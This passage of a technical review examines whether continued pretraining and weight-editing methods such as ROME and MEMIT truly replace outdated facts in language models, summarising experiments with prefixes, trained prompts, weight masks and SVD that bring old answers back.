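|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 6.96 | 17.65 | 72% |
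| Llama, continued pretraining | 8.83 | 19.29 | 69% |
| Llama, fine-tuning, then continued pretraining | 10.25 | 20.94 | 67% |
| Mistral, before training | 5.83 | 14.07 | 71% |
| Mistral, continued pretraining | 9.57 | 19.00 | 67% |
| Mistral, fine-tuning | 10.77 | 19.52 | 64% |

Outdated answers are well above the floor here, and both models gave more of them after continued pretraining than before, although up-to-date answers increased by a larger proportion. One likely reason is that the questions are about people, and a current biography usually lists former jobs and teams along with present ones. The training text may therefore have taught the models the old fact again, or for the first time.

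This is evidence against wholesale replacement. However, the averages can't show whether the models lack a changed fact or have it but weight it differently, because Tang and colleagues did not test which changed facts the models could produce under other conditions.

The results provide some evidence that old answers interfere with learning new ones. Continued pretraining raised Llama's score on uncharted facts, which have no older answer, by 4.2 percentage points, but its score on the latest answers to evolved facts by only 1.9. For Mistral, the gains were 4.9 and 3.7. Unlike in EvolvingQA, the models learned facts more easily when there was no older answer. The comparison is imperfect because the evolved facts concern people whose pages attract more readers. Tang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on questions taught the models more about obscure subjects than about popular ones, as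 one would expect if years of text about a well-known person strengthen the old answer.

When the prompt contained a sentence with the latest answer, continued pretraining raised Llama's outdated-only answers from 8.2% to 12.4% but lowered Mistral's from 6.4% to 4.9%.

### Traces of facts that a model no longer gives

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, studied the traces of forgotten facts by adding 20 invented facts to Qwen3 models one at a time. Their training text consisted of statements about single facts, so this was fine-tuning rather than continued pretraining on ordinary text. For each fact, they trained a LoRA update and merged it into the weights. They trained on either one repeated statement of the fact or 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions and consequences.

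After training on the twentieth fact, the 4-billion-parameter model answered 1% of questions about the first 19 correctly if it had trained on repeated statements, and 46% if it had trained on varied examples. A further experiment showed that this difference came from how the model was trained on the later facts. However it had learned an earlier fact, its accuracy on that fact was 8–9% after it trained on ten later facts as repeated statements, and 44–48% after it trained on them as varied examples. Part of the difference may be due to the size of the updates, because repeated statements changed the weights more.

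O'Neill and colleagues then looked at 54 cases in which a model trained on repeated statements had failed every question about an earlier fact. Learning the fact had raised the log-probability of a sentence stating it, and in the median case 69% of that increase remained. About 69% of the wrong answers in these cases contained material from a later fact, so the newer training was affecting answers about other subjects.

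They scored whether the models retained earlier additions, not whether an outdated answer beat its successor. The 20 facts did not replace one another. Still, the result suggests that EvolvingQA's exact-match scores could miss traces of the updated facts. The forced choice would detect those traces only where the update made the new answer more probable than the old one. Kim and colleagues did not report the margins, so a small shift towards the new answers could have gone unnoticed.

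### Six models on newer web text

In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results for continued pretraining. They trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the OLMo2, Llama and Gemma families, on educational web pages collected after each model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its original training text ends. The main training set had 6 billion tokens. They tested the models on true-or-false and four-option questions generated from daily news, separating questions about events before the cutoff from those about later events.

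Five of the six models improved on later events. Macro-F1, which weights each answer class equally, rose by an average of 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1, with changes ranging from +0.09 for OLMo2-7B to −0.01 for Llama-3.2-1B. Five models also improved on events before the cutoff, where the average gain across all six was 0.027. In EvolvingQA, by contrast, full training steadily worsened recall of unchanged facts. The training text may explain the difference. Only 30–40% of the web addresses in these collections were new, and the rest had appeared in earlier collections. The six models therefore trained again on much of what they had already learned, while T5-large in EvolvingQA trained only on the changed parts of articles.

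Models forget a good deal during this training, which the averages hide. On true-or-false questions about events before the cutoff, OLMo2-7B changed 26.0% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong. Across 191 combinations of model and training settings, Öncel and colleagues found that models lost roughly 0.6 correct answers for every one they gained. Repeated updating did not make the forgetting worse. When they trained Llama-3.2-3B on three successive six-month blocks of text, its score on events before the cutoff went from 0.536 to 0.535. Its score on the newest block rose from 0.507 to 0.589, almost the same as after training on all the text at once.

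None of these figures measures how often the models gave outdated answers, because Öncel and colleagues scored only whether an answer was right, not whether a wrong answer had been right at an earlier date. Most news questions also have no earlier answer that a model could give instead. Newly learned facts can't explain all of the gains, since the average gain was still 0.028 on questions about pages published after the last training text. The researchers attribute this to knowledge and reasoning that fit the period better. They may be right, but it means that a higher score on recent events is not a count of updated facts.

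Two other studies from 2026 include the date in questions about old facts, so that the old answer is correct. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) follows continued pretraining with a form of preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. This raised the score on dated questions about old facts from 0.782 to 0.954, while weight-editing methods reached at most 0.303. But the training text included questions about the old facts, so the score does not show that the model would have kept them without training on them again. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) trained Gemma-2-9B on facts such as who coached Tottenham Hotspur in each year, with undated questions for recent years and dated ones for all of 2001 to 2023. It recommends including historical facts in later training if the model is to keep them.

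## Edited facts that revert when the prompt mentions the old answer

Weight editing changes one stated fact, so the researcher knows exactly which old answer should disappear. By the usual score, it nearly always does. With ROME, for example, the outdated-answer rate on single edits is close to zero. But edited models often return to the old answer when text about it comes before the question. That text may bring back a fact the edit left in place, or it may just give the model a word to copy.

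### How ROME writes a fact

Meng and colleagues first looked for where a model retrieves a fact. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 factual statements and added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they restored single internal states to their noise-free values. Restoring the layer 15 state at the last token of the name brought back 8.7 points. Most of the effect at that token came from MLPs, which peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. ROME therefore edits an MLP in a middle layer to change its output at the last token of the subject.

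An MLP has two matrices. The first turns the residual-stream vector into a list of activations, and the second, W, turns those activations into the vector that the MLP adds back to the stream. Meng and colleagues treat W as a store of key-value pairs, in which the activations are the key k, the output is the value v, and Wk ≈ v for each pair. In the prompt "The prime minister of the United Kingdom is", the key at "Kingdom" identifies the country and the value contains the information the model has stored about it.

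ROME computes the key for an edit, k\*, by putting each of 50 short random texts in front of the subject's name and averaging the activations at the name's last token.

ROME uses gradient descent to find the value, a vector v\*, while keeping every weight fixed. It searches for a v\* that makes the model answer "Burnham" when v\* replaces the MLP's output at "Kingdom". A penalty discourages vectors that change how the model continues "United Kingdom is a", so that the model still treats the United Kingdom as a country.

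ROME then changes W so that the key produces the new value:

Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C describes how keys are distributed in ordinary text, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia. The added term is a column vector times a row vector, which makes it a rank-one matrix. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. Of all the changes that achieve this, ROME's disturbs the other stored pairs least, measured by squared error.

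The same formula gives the edited layer's output for any other key k:

Ŵk = Wk + c · (v\* − Wk\*), where c = ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The factor c is 1 when k equals k\* and close to 0 for most unrelated subjects. These models compute each token's state from that token and the ones before it, so a prefix to the question can change the key at "Kingdom", and therefore c, but text after the name can't. If a prefix lowers c to 0.6 and leaves Wk roughly equal to Wk\*, the layer outputs about 0.4Wk\* + 0.6v\*, which includes 40% of its old output. The other layers still have their original weights.

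### How MEMIT spreads many edits

MEMIT, as *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* describes it, divides each edit among a range of layers, which for the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. For each fact it first finds a target vector z for the subject's last token at the top of that range, again by gradient descent. It then works upwards from layer 3. At layer l it asks the MLP to supply this share of the remaining gap:

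r = (z − h) / (L − l + 1)

Here h is the current state at layer L, the top layer of the range. MEMIT assigns a sixth of the gap to layer 3, a fifth of what is left to layer 4, and so on, with the remainder going to layer 8. It recomputes the states after editing each layer, because a change in one layer affects all the later ones.

With many facts, the keys form a matrix K and the gaps a matrix R, and the change to a layer's weights is

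Δ = RKᵀ (C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ represents the associations already in the layer, multiplied by a weight that sets how strongly they are protected. ROME makes its one key produce exactly the new value. MEMIT minimises the total error over old and new key-value pairs, so the output for an individual fact may fall somewhat short of its target.

### The efficacy score

Meng and colleagues built the CounterFact dataset to test such edits. Each of its 21,919 records pairs a true statement with a false one that the model should adopt, so the "old" answer is the true one. The efficacy score is the share of edits after which the model assigns the new answer a higher probability than the old one. Ignoring ties, the remaining share is the outdated-preference rate.

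| Model and edit | Efficacy score | Old answer more probable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2% | 77.8% |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME, single edits | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3% | 83.7% |
| GPT-J, ROME, single edits | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| GPT-J, ROME, 10,000 edits in one model | 50.2% | 49.8% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT, 10,000 edits in one model | 98.9% | 1.1% |

The 49.8% for ROME after 10,000 edits is more likely a sign of a broken model than of a large return of old facts. On questions about similar subjects that the edits should have left alone, the same model ranked the correct answer higher only 50.2% of the time, so its answers were close to chance on both measures.

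The near-zero rates for single edits have a different weakness. ROME computes a value vector that makes the model give the new answer to one prompt, and the efficacy score tests the model on that same prompt. Paraphrases are a harder test, but the new answer was still more probable than the old one on 96.4% of them in GPT-2 XL and 99.1% in GPT-J. However, a model could pass both tests by linking the subject's name to the new answer, regardless of what the rest of the sentence means.

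*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests edited models with negated prompts. In one example, the edit changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, but the edited model also completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". Models edited with the negated sentence instead still tended to answer "English" to the plain question. All nine editing methods tested failed on negated questions, on all four datasets.

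### Three prefixes that mention the old answer

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, left the question as it was and put text about the old answer in front of it. They used three kinds of prefix:

- a summary of the old answer's Wikipedia article, at most three sentences long;
- the old answer itself, repeated several times;
- a question that contains the subject, the relation and the old answer, such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

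OM is the share of cases in which the model's prediction matches the old answer. OP is the share in which the old answer is more probable than the new one, which makes it a forced-choice rate.

The table gives results for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on cases from CounterFact. AlphaEdit is a later editing method that restricts the weight change to protect other facts, and MEND uses a second network to predict the change. The efficacy scores are for the cases with the Wikipedia prefix. All figures are percentages.

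| Method | Efficacy | Wikipedia, OM | Wikipedia, OP | Repetition, OM | Question, OM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100 | 54.95 | 58.24 | 61.74 | 38.37 |
| MEMIT | 100 | 52.75 | 54.95 | 40.15 | 37.21 |
| AlphaEdit | 100 | 72.53 | 73.62 | 68.18 | 34.52 |
| MEND | 98.31 | 35.16 | 39.56 | 34.47 | 33.73 |
| Fine-tuning | 100 | 49.45 | 51.65 | 30.68 | 29.07 |

Xie and colleagues built the test set from failures, so the table's 55% for ROME is not the share of all its edits that revert when a Wikipedia summary comes first. They took facts that the unedited model answered correctly, edited them with ROME, added the prefixes and kept only the cases in which the old answer came back. They did the same with MEMIT and MEND and pooled the results, which left 323 cases with a Wikipedia prefix, 484 with a repetition and 204 with a question. They do not report how many cases they started from.

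Depending on the missing total, the reversion rate over all candidate cases could differ widely. If ROME reverted on 55% of the cases in the set, its rate over 1,000 candidates would be 5.5% if 100 had entered the set and 49.5% if 900 had. The three prefixes also can't be ranked against each other, because each has its own filtered set.

The filter undermines the comparison between methods a little less. Xie and colleagues did not use AlphaEdit to select the cases, so selection for its failures can't explain its 72.53%. Selection for ROME's failures could have raised ROME's 54.95%, yet that figure is still lower. The sample is small, though. All the OM figures for the Wikipedia prefix are consistent with 91 cases, which would give ROME's figure a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

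Two Qwen2.5 models gave similar results on CounterFact. With the Wikipedia prefix, ROME's OM was 55.95% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 59.52% for the 14-billion-parameter one. On the other dataset, ZsRE, the two measures sometimes differed widely. With a Wikipedia prefix, the 14-billion-parameter model edited with MEMIT preferred the old answer in 95.45% of cases but produced it in 31.82%.

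The experiment shows that an edit can score 100 on efficacy and still revert, and that this happens with every method tested. Measuring how often it happens would require an unfiltered set of edits.

### What happens inside the model

Xie and colleagues ran each edited model on the question with and without the prefix. To find where the prefix has its effect, they copied the state of a single token at a single layer from the run with the prefix into the run without it, and observed how the answer changed.

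Copying a state at either of two positions changed the probabilities of the answers. At the last token of the subject, a state from an early layer made the new answer much less probable. At the last token of the prompt, a state from a late layer made the old answer more probable than the new one.

Xie and colleagues examined both places with the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion to an intermediate vector, skipping the remaining layers, to estimate roughly which words are most probable at that point. At the subject's last token, the new answer was less probable with the prefix than without it, most clearly around layers 5 to 15, but it still ranked above the old answer. This would fit a lower value of c in ROME's formula, though they did not measure c.

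The old answer enters later, through attention. When Xie and colleagues switched off selected late attention layers, the states they copied no longer made the old answer win. They then looked within the layers at individual units, called attention heads, and switched off those whose output gave the old answer a probability above 0.1 under the logit lens. In LLaMA3-8B-Instruct edited with ROME, the old answer's average probability fell from 57.17% to 35.58%, while the new answer's rose from 16.49% to 20.71%. These heads are therefore part of the cause, but not all of it, because the old answer was still more probable than the new one.

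The researchers also split each head's output matrix into directions and found that a few of them carry most of the old answer. When they applied the logit lens to the most important 5% of directions in one head of layer 27, the old answer was among the top five words in 64% of cases and the new answer in under 5%. Removing the top 10% of directions in the selected heads lowered the old answer's probability from 61.41% to 48.64%.

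The measurements don't establish Xie and colleagues' claim that these heads and directions hold the original knowledge, because the prefix itself contains the old answer. A head that only copied "Joe Biden" from the prefix to the end of the prompt would also give "Joe Biden" a high probability, and switching it off would also make the old answer less likely.

### Copying or remembering?

Unedited models also routinely copy words from the prompt. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models and found that any word in the prompt becomes more probable as an answer, even a single random word unrelated to the question. Words that started with a probability between 0.001% and 0.1% often became 10 to 100 times as probable. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones.

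The effect depends on particular attention heads. For questions about capital cities, Niu and colleagues found 36 such heads among the 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B. The wrong capital ranked about 1,757th among possible next words without context and about 38th when the prompt mentioned it. With the 36 heads switched off, it fell back to about 1,290th. These heads behave like the ones Xie and colleagues found, but nobody has shown that they are the same heads.

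Copying of this kind does not always change the answer. In the same test on capitals, the correct city still ranked first when the distracting text was present. However, that text was about other countries, and the models' knowledge of the capitals was intact.

Xie and colleagues report no control for copying, such as the same kind of prefix about an unrelated politician.

In *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) used each editing method to make 1,000 edits from the CounterFact dataset, without choosing edits for their tendency to revert. They put a sentence of at most 20 words before each question. The sentence named the old answer, the new answer or the subject, or contained a word related to one of them. For example, if an edit changed the answer from basketball to soccer, a sentence could refer to the old answer by mentioning FIBA, the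 international basketball federation, without naming the sport. An edit counted as a success only if the model's next 50 tokens contained the new answer and did not contain the old one.

The unedited model was run on the same prompts as a control for copying. It was not edited to give the false answer, so if it gives that answer after a prefix mentions it, the prefix is responsible. The table shows the success rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

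| Sentence before the question | Unedited model | After MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 90.9% |
| Names the subject | 1.1% | 86.4% |
| Names the old answer | 0.4% | 46.4% |
| Names the new answer | 40.1% | 93.6% |
| Contains a word related to the old answer | 0.9% | 72.7% |
| Contains a word related to the new answer | 13.0% | 88.0% |

Naming the old answer in the prompt cut the success rate of MEMIT's edits by 44.5 percentage points. The unedited model gave the false new answer 38.8 points more often when the prompt named it. The two effects are similar in size, so copying from the prompt could account for most of the drop, but the comparison is rough because one figure counts lost successes and the other counts false answers.

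The drop also doesn't measure how often the model gives the outdated answer, because failures include replies that give neither answer or both. In one example from Park and colleagues, the model gives Jalil Lespert's mother tongue as Dutch, the new answer, and adds that he understands French. They count this reply as a failure because it mentions French, the old answer, although it states the edited fact correctly.

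Sentences that only hint at the old answer still reduced MEMIT's success by 18.2 points, which simple copying can't explain because the word isn't in the prompt. But hints also affect the unedited model, where a word related to the false answer raised that answer's rate by 11.7 points. For example, mentioning a football league makes "soccer" a more likely continuation whether or not the model associates Michael Jordan with soccer.

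Park and colleagues replaced the related word with a random one to separate the related word's effect from that of having any prefix at all. This time they checked only the first 10 tokens of the reply. When the prefix was plain text before the question, the related word made little difference, with success at 86.5% against 88.2% for a random word. When the same sentence came as a user message, success was 73.9% with the related word and 85.2% with a random one. Associations with the old answer therefore matter in a chat, where an edited model would normally be used.

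Park and colleagues also developed a method, CoRE, to make edits less likely to revert. It computes each edit with prefixes that name the subject, the old answer and the new one, and penalises differences between the resulting internal states. When the prompt included a sentence naming the old answer, CoRE's edits succeeded 55.4% of the time, compared with 46.4% for MEMIT. With a hint, the rates were 83.1% and 72.7%. ROME and MEMIT also average over prefixes, but theirs have little to do with the fact, which seems to be part of the reason their edits revert.

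Users can also argue directly for the old answer. *SAKE* (2025), which presents a rival to the editing method ROME, tested both methods with one prompt that cast doubt on the new answer and another that suggested the old answer was correct. ROME's edits held up less well. The test is realistic because users do contradict chatbots, but a model that returns to the old answer may only be agreeing with the user.

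*Editing the Mind of Giants* (2024), an older survey of the field's problems, reports that edited models revert more easily on popular facts. It isn't obvious why popularity would matter if models were only repeating a word from the prompt. It would matter if the old fact were still stored, since models have presumably seen popular facts more often in training.

### A prefix that names no particular answer

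The strongest evidence that old facts remain in an edited model comes from adding the same trained prefix to every question. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) trained such a prefix on 1,000 edited facts and tested it on 1,000 others. The prefix consists of 16 vectors that are fed to the model as if they were word vectors. Training adjusts only these vectors, not the model's weights, to make the edited model give the old answer.

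The experiments covered five editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. On average, the prefix brought back the unedited model's top prediction for 80.07% of the test facts. For Llama 3, the figure was 84% after MEMIT and 85% after AlphaEdit. A prefix made of ordinary text tokens did so for 49.0%. Finding that text requires access to the model, but anyone can then paste it into a prompt.

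Copying can't explain this, because the researchers fixed the prefix before the test, so it could not contain the right answer for each new subject. The prefix might make common answers more likely in general, since CounterFact's records use only 749 different objects, but that alone would not match each subject with the right one. Guessing may help in some cases, such as when a French-sounding name suggests that a person's mother tongue is French.

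Measurements inside the models make it unlikely that guessing explains most of the recovery. Baser and colleagues gave the same prefix to MEMIT-edited models and their unedited originals, then compared the final-layer vectors at the last token of the prompt. A similarity of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Without the prefix, the similarity between edited and unedited vectors was 0.80 for GPT-2 XL, 0.68 for GPT-J and 0.66 for Llama 3. With the prefix, it was about 0.99 in all three, so the edited models were computing almost the same thing as the originals.

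ROME's formula suggests how this could happen, and MEMIT changes each layer in a similar way. The edit adds a matrix to W, whose contribution depends on the key. Baser and colleagues measured this contribution at the subject's last token and found that the prefix reduced it by 82% in GPT-2 XL, 87% in GPT-J and 64% in Llama 3. If that contribution is small, the original weights largely determine the answer, and they still make the old answer more likely.

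This is hard to reconcile with the idea that an edit replaces the old answer, at least for these editing methods. It doesn't show how the edit stops the model from giving the old answer under an ordinary prompt. With the prefix, the edit's contribution shrank about as much for facts whose old answer didn't return as for facts whose old answer did, so a weaker edit can't be the whole explanation for the old answers returning. Baser and colleagues say they have not established the causal mechanism.

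## Restoring old answers by removing part of an edit

If an edit only blocks the old fact, removing the block should bring back the old answer to an ordinary question. Holmov and colleagues tested this by setting a small share of the edited weights to zero. They zeroed the same positions in the weight matrix for every fact, so the choice of positions could not encode the answer to any one question. Most of the old answers came back. This is good evidence that edits don't fully replace old facts, but weaker evidence for the mechanism Holmov and colleagues propose.

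### One mask for every edit

A mask K is a grid of ones and zeros with the same shape as the edited matrix Ŵ. The masked model uses

Ŵ ⊙ K

which multiplies each weight by the number at its position. A one keeps the weight and a zero deletes it, including the part that was there before the edit. The mask therefore does more than undo the edit at those positions.

For ROME, Holmov and colleagues made 3,000 separate edits from CounterFact, trained a single mask on the 3,000 edited matrices, and tested it on 1,700 other edits. For MEMIT, which spreads its edits over several layers, they wrote 1,000 facts into one model at once, trained a mask on the last edited layer, and tested it on another batch of 1,000 edits. They trained a separate mask for each combination of model and editing method.

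The training had three aims. The first was to restore the old answer, and the loss for this aim is simply the margin:

L_restore = log P(new) − log P(old)

Training pushes the margin down to −3, where the old answer is e³, or about 20, times as probable as the new one. The second aim was to remove few weights, with a penalty if the mask deletes more than 10% of them. The third was to keep the model's other behaviour. For this, Holmov and colleagues used the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to compare the masked model's output with the unedited model's. The total loss is

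L = β · KL + max(0, share removed − 0.10) + max(0, L_restore + 3)

where β sets the weight of the third aim. Once the mask meets the first two aims, their terms are zero, and training only brings the masked model closer to the original.

Gradient descent can't directly train a mask of ones and zeros, so the researchers trained values between 0 and 1 and then rounded them, using a different threshold for each model. For Qwen2.5 edited with ROME, the final mask removed 15.3% of the weights, more than the target of 10%.

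### How many old answers returned

The table compares each edited model with and without the mask. The masked figures are for edits not used to train the mask. "Old answer preferred" comes from a forced choice between the old and new answers. "Same top word" is the share of questions on which the model's most probable next word matches the unedited model's. The perplexities are for ordinary Wikipedia text.

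| Model and method | Weights removed from the layer | Old answer preferred, edited → masked | Same top word, edited → masked | Perplexity, unedited → edited → masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 10.0% | 0.2% → 82% | 1.0% → 77% | 17.80 → 44.51 → 25.68 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, ROME | 10.0% | 0.0% → 79% | 0.5% → 72% | 9.46 → 9.59 → 10.14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ROME | 15.3% | 1.7% → 68% | 3.1% → 66% | 7.43 → 8.07 → 7.76 |
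| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 4.5% | 7.2% → 74% | 14.4% → 78% | 17.80 → 17.90 → 19.00 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, MEMIT | 8.8% | 0.2% → 78% | 0.6% → 65% | 9.46 → 10.78 → 12.53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MEMIT | 7.9% | 0.0% → 70% | 0.3% → 60% | 7.43 → 7.66 → 7.74 |

The masked models preferred the old answer in 82–90% of cases on the training edits. On unseen edits, the rate was almost the same for GPT-2 XL edited with ROME (83%, compared with 82% on the training edits), but it fell from 87% to 68% for Qwen2.5.

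The masks mostly kept the models' general language ability. ROME had badly damaged GPT-2 XL, and the mask reversed about 70% of the rise in perplexity. But LLaMA-3.2 got worse, with perplexity about a third higher after MEMIT and the mask than before the edits.

Even a perfect reversal would score below 100% on the forced choice, because unedited GPT-2 XL ranks the true answer higher in only 77.8% of cases across CounterFact as a whole. The mask's 82% is slightly above that level. GPT-2 XL may be more accurate than average on the ten relations in this test, or the mask may push it towards old answers more strongly than its original weights did. The unedited models' rates on the test facts would show which explanation is right, but Holmov and colleagues don't report them.

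The top-word scores are also hard to interpret, because the unedited model's top word is often not the old answer. Baser and colleagues gave questions of this kind to unedited models and had another language model grade the replies. GPT-2 XL answered 21.7% correctly, GPT-J 33.0% and Llama 3 8B 52.8%. So when masked GPT-2 XL matches its unedited version on 77% of questions, many of those matches are probably on a word like "the" or on a wrong answer. The matches show that the model behaves as it did before the edit, but not necessarily that it retrieves the old fact.

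### The over-attention explanation

Holmov and colleagues propose that later attention layers give too much weight to the edited layer's amplified signal, an effect they call over-attention. They also propose that the MLPs in later layers keep processing the old fact much as before.

A test of this idea used the logit lens to estimate how much each layer's attention and MLP contributed to the answer's logit. In GPT-2 XL edited with ROME, the edited layer contributed 4.55, compared with 0.13 in the unedited model. Attention contributions rose sharply in the following layers, while later MLP contributions were broadly similar for old and new facts. In LLaMA-3.2, the edited layer's contribution changed only modestly. The main increase came from attention in layers 19–21, and MLP contributions also rose in layers 20–22. The mask removed these peaks in both models.

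The LLaMA-3.2 result calls for some caution because the measured probabilities were very low. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL, new answers had an average probability of 87%, compared with 4.5% for old answers before editing. In LLaMA-3.2, these averages were 0.02% and 0.002%. Unless the measurement used a different form of the word from the one the model normally writes, LLaMA-3.2 would almost never have given the new answer, and the forced-choice test compared two very unlikely words.

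A large contribution from attention doesn't necessarily mean that the model attends more to the edited subject. Roughly, an attention head computes

output = Σ_j α_j V h_j

where h_j is the state at position j, V is a fixed matrix and α_j is the attention weight on that position. If the edit makes the signal in h_j much stronger, the head passes on a stronger signal even when α_j stays the same. The logit lens can't tell these two cases apart.

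*Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measured attention weights directly to study a side effect of editing in GPT-J. After an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in New York, for example, the model may also place other landmarks there if the prompt mentions the tower. Larger changes in the attention weights on the edited subject correlated with a higher probability of this error (0.53 and 0.55 in two tests). When Wang and colleagues replaced the attention weights in ten consecutive layers with those of the unedited model, the wrong answer's probability fell by 54% in one test and 90% in the other, so over-attention in the literal sense does occur and causes errors.

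It is less clear that edits need over-attention to succeed. Wang and colleagues also developed a training penalty that limits the change in the attention heads most affected by an edit. It reduced these errors considerably but lowered editing success by only 0.19%. If over-attention were the main reason edits work, limiting it should have lowered success much more. But the penalty covers only some heads, so over-attention in the others may have been enough for the edits to succeed.

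Holmov and colleagues also tested whether edits need the masked weights by keeping the mask on while ROME made new edits. The success rate dropped from 98% to 38%. They conclude that edits do need these weights, but that is too strong, since more than a third of the edits still worked. Part of the drop may also come from deleting a tenth of the weights, regardless of which ones, because ROME's formula guarantees the intended output only for the complete matrix. A random mask of the same size would show how many edits fail for this reason, but Holmov and colleagues don't report one.

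### Does "restored" mean "never overwritten"?

Holmov and colleagues infer that ROME and MEMIT never overwrote the old facts, because masking part of an edit restores the old answers. But an edit could overwrite the copy of a fact in one layer, and the mask could then weaken the new answer enough for copies in other layers to produce the old one.

Their comparison with simpler ways of removing weights fits this explanation. They set the largest weights in the edited matrix to zero, whether or not the edit had changed them much. To bring back most old answers, they had to remove about 40% of the matrix's weights in GPT-2 XL and 50% in LLaMA-3.2. Setting those weights to zero worked far better than resetting them to their values before the edit. If the old answers depended on what this matrix had stored, restoring the original values should have worked at least as well, so much of what supports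 those answers is probably in other layers. This is still evidence that the edit did not replace the old fact in the model as a whole, but it leaves open whether the edit replaced the fact in the layer it changed.

The old answers may also come from the mask's training. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2020) found in *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models* that choosing which weights to keep can teach a model a new task about as well as fine-tuning does. The edited matrix in GPT-2 XL has about 10 million weights, which gives a mask enough choices to learn a general preference for old answers.

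But the mask can't have memorised the answers to the test edits, because those edits concern new subjects. The same is true of Baser and colleagues' trained prefix. A preference for common answers wouldn't help much either, because "English" is the old answer in some CounterFact records and the new answer in others.

As a further control, Baser and colleagues applied such masks to unedited models, where a mask that taught the model to give true answers should also raise its score. Instead, GPT-2 XL's share of correct answers fell from 21.7% to between 4.4% and 14.3%, depending on which editing method the mask had been trained to reverse. GPT-J's scores also fell, and Llama 3 8B's stayed within four points of its original 52.8%. This control measures free answers, though, so it doesn't rule out a shift in the forced choice between the old and new answers.

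The trained prefix, by contrast, raised the share of correct answers in unedited Llama 3 8B from 52.8% to 63–77%. The prefix may help the model retrieve facts it normally fails to give, or it may just make the model name an answer instead of writing something vague. In either case, a correct answer given with the prefix isn't necessarily one the model would have given before the edit. Baser and colleagues caution that recovering an answer does not prove that the original fact is intact inside the model.

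A third problem is that the training and test edits are similar. Both sets use the same ten relations, and the 1,700 test facts have only 204 different old answers. Holmov and colleagues therefore tried the ROME masks on 1,000 edits from ten other relations. GPT-2 XL preferred the old answer in 77% of these cases, compared with 82% for the original ten relations. In LLaMA-3.2 the rate fell further, from 79% to 59%. Most of the effect carries over to new relations, but Holmov and colleagues did not report this test for Qwen2.5 or MEMIT, or repeat it with answers that never occurred in training.

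Two more controls would help:

- **A third answer.** If an edit changes someone's mother tongue from French to English, the researchers could check whether the masked model also prefers French to German. A forced choice between French and English can't show whether the mask restored the old answer or only weakened the new one.
- **Facts the model never knew.** If the mask "restores" correct answers as often for these as for known facts, the result is not evidence of stored knowledge. Holmov and colleagues don't separate the two groups.

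By Holmov and colleagues' measure, the edit had changed the masked positions in GPT-2 XL only about a tenth as much as the matrix as a whole (1.85 against 18.47), and only 18% of the deleted weights were among those that ROME had changed most. The mask therefore deleted mostly original weight, which is also hard to explain if the edit simply added a block on the old answer. Deleting these weights may have interrupted a path that the edit depends on, as they argue, but it may also have reversed the answer in some other way. Deleting the 30% of weights that the edit had changed most restored over 90% of old answers, which is more direct evidence that the edit itself was suppressing them.

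### Removing the strongest components

A method that restores old answers without training rules out the possibility that training created them. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), Youssef, Zhao and colleagues reversed edits this way using only the edited weights, without the original model or any information about the edited fact.

Their method relies on singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices:

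W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The numbers σ give each component's strength, strongest first. ROME adds a rank-one matrix to the original weights, and this addition has to be strong to change the answer. Youssef and colleagues therefore expected to find it among the first few components. In GPT-2 XL, the strongest component was almost the same as ROME's addition, with a similarity of 0.98, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity was 0.77 in GPT-J and only 0.20 in Llama 3 8B, where the edit was spread over several components.

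They removed the k strongest components and kept the rest. The table gives the best result for each model on 310 ROME edits, each made separately. KL divergence measures how much the model's next-word probabilities differ from the unedited model's.

| Model | Components removed | Original top word returned | Edited answer remained | KL divergence, before → after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% | 6.04 → 0.01 |
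| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% | 11.57 → 0.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% | 10.07 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10 | 62.9% | 27.4% | 8.99 → 1.72 |

The top-word score has the same weakness here as in the mask experiment. In 10 of the 20 examples that Youssef and colleagues print for this test, the original model's reply begins with "the" or "a". The KL divergence is more informative because it covers all possible next words. In GPT-2 XL it is close to zero after the removal, so the model's old preferences have returned almost exactly, including any preference for the old answer. In Qwen2.5 the recovery is partial.

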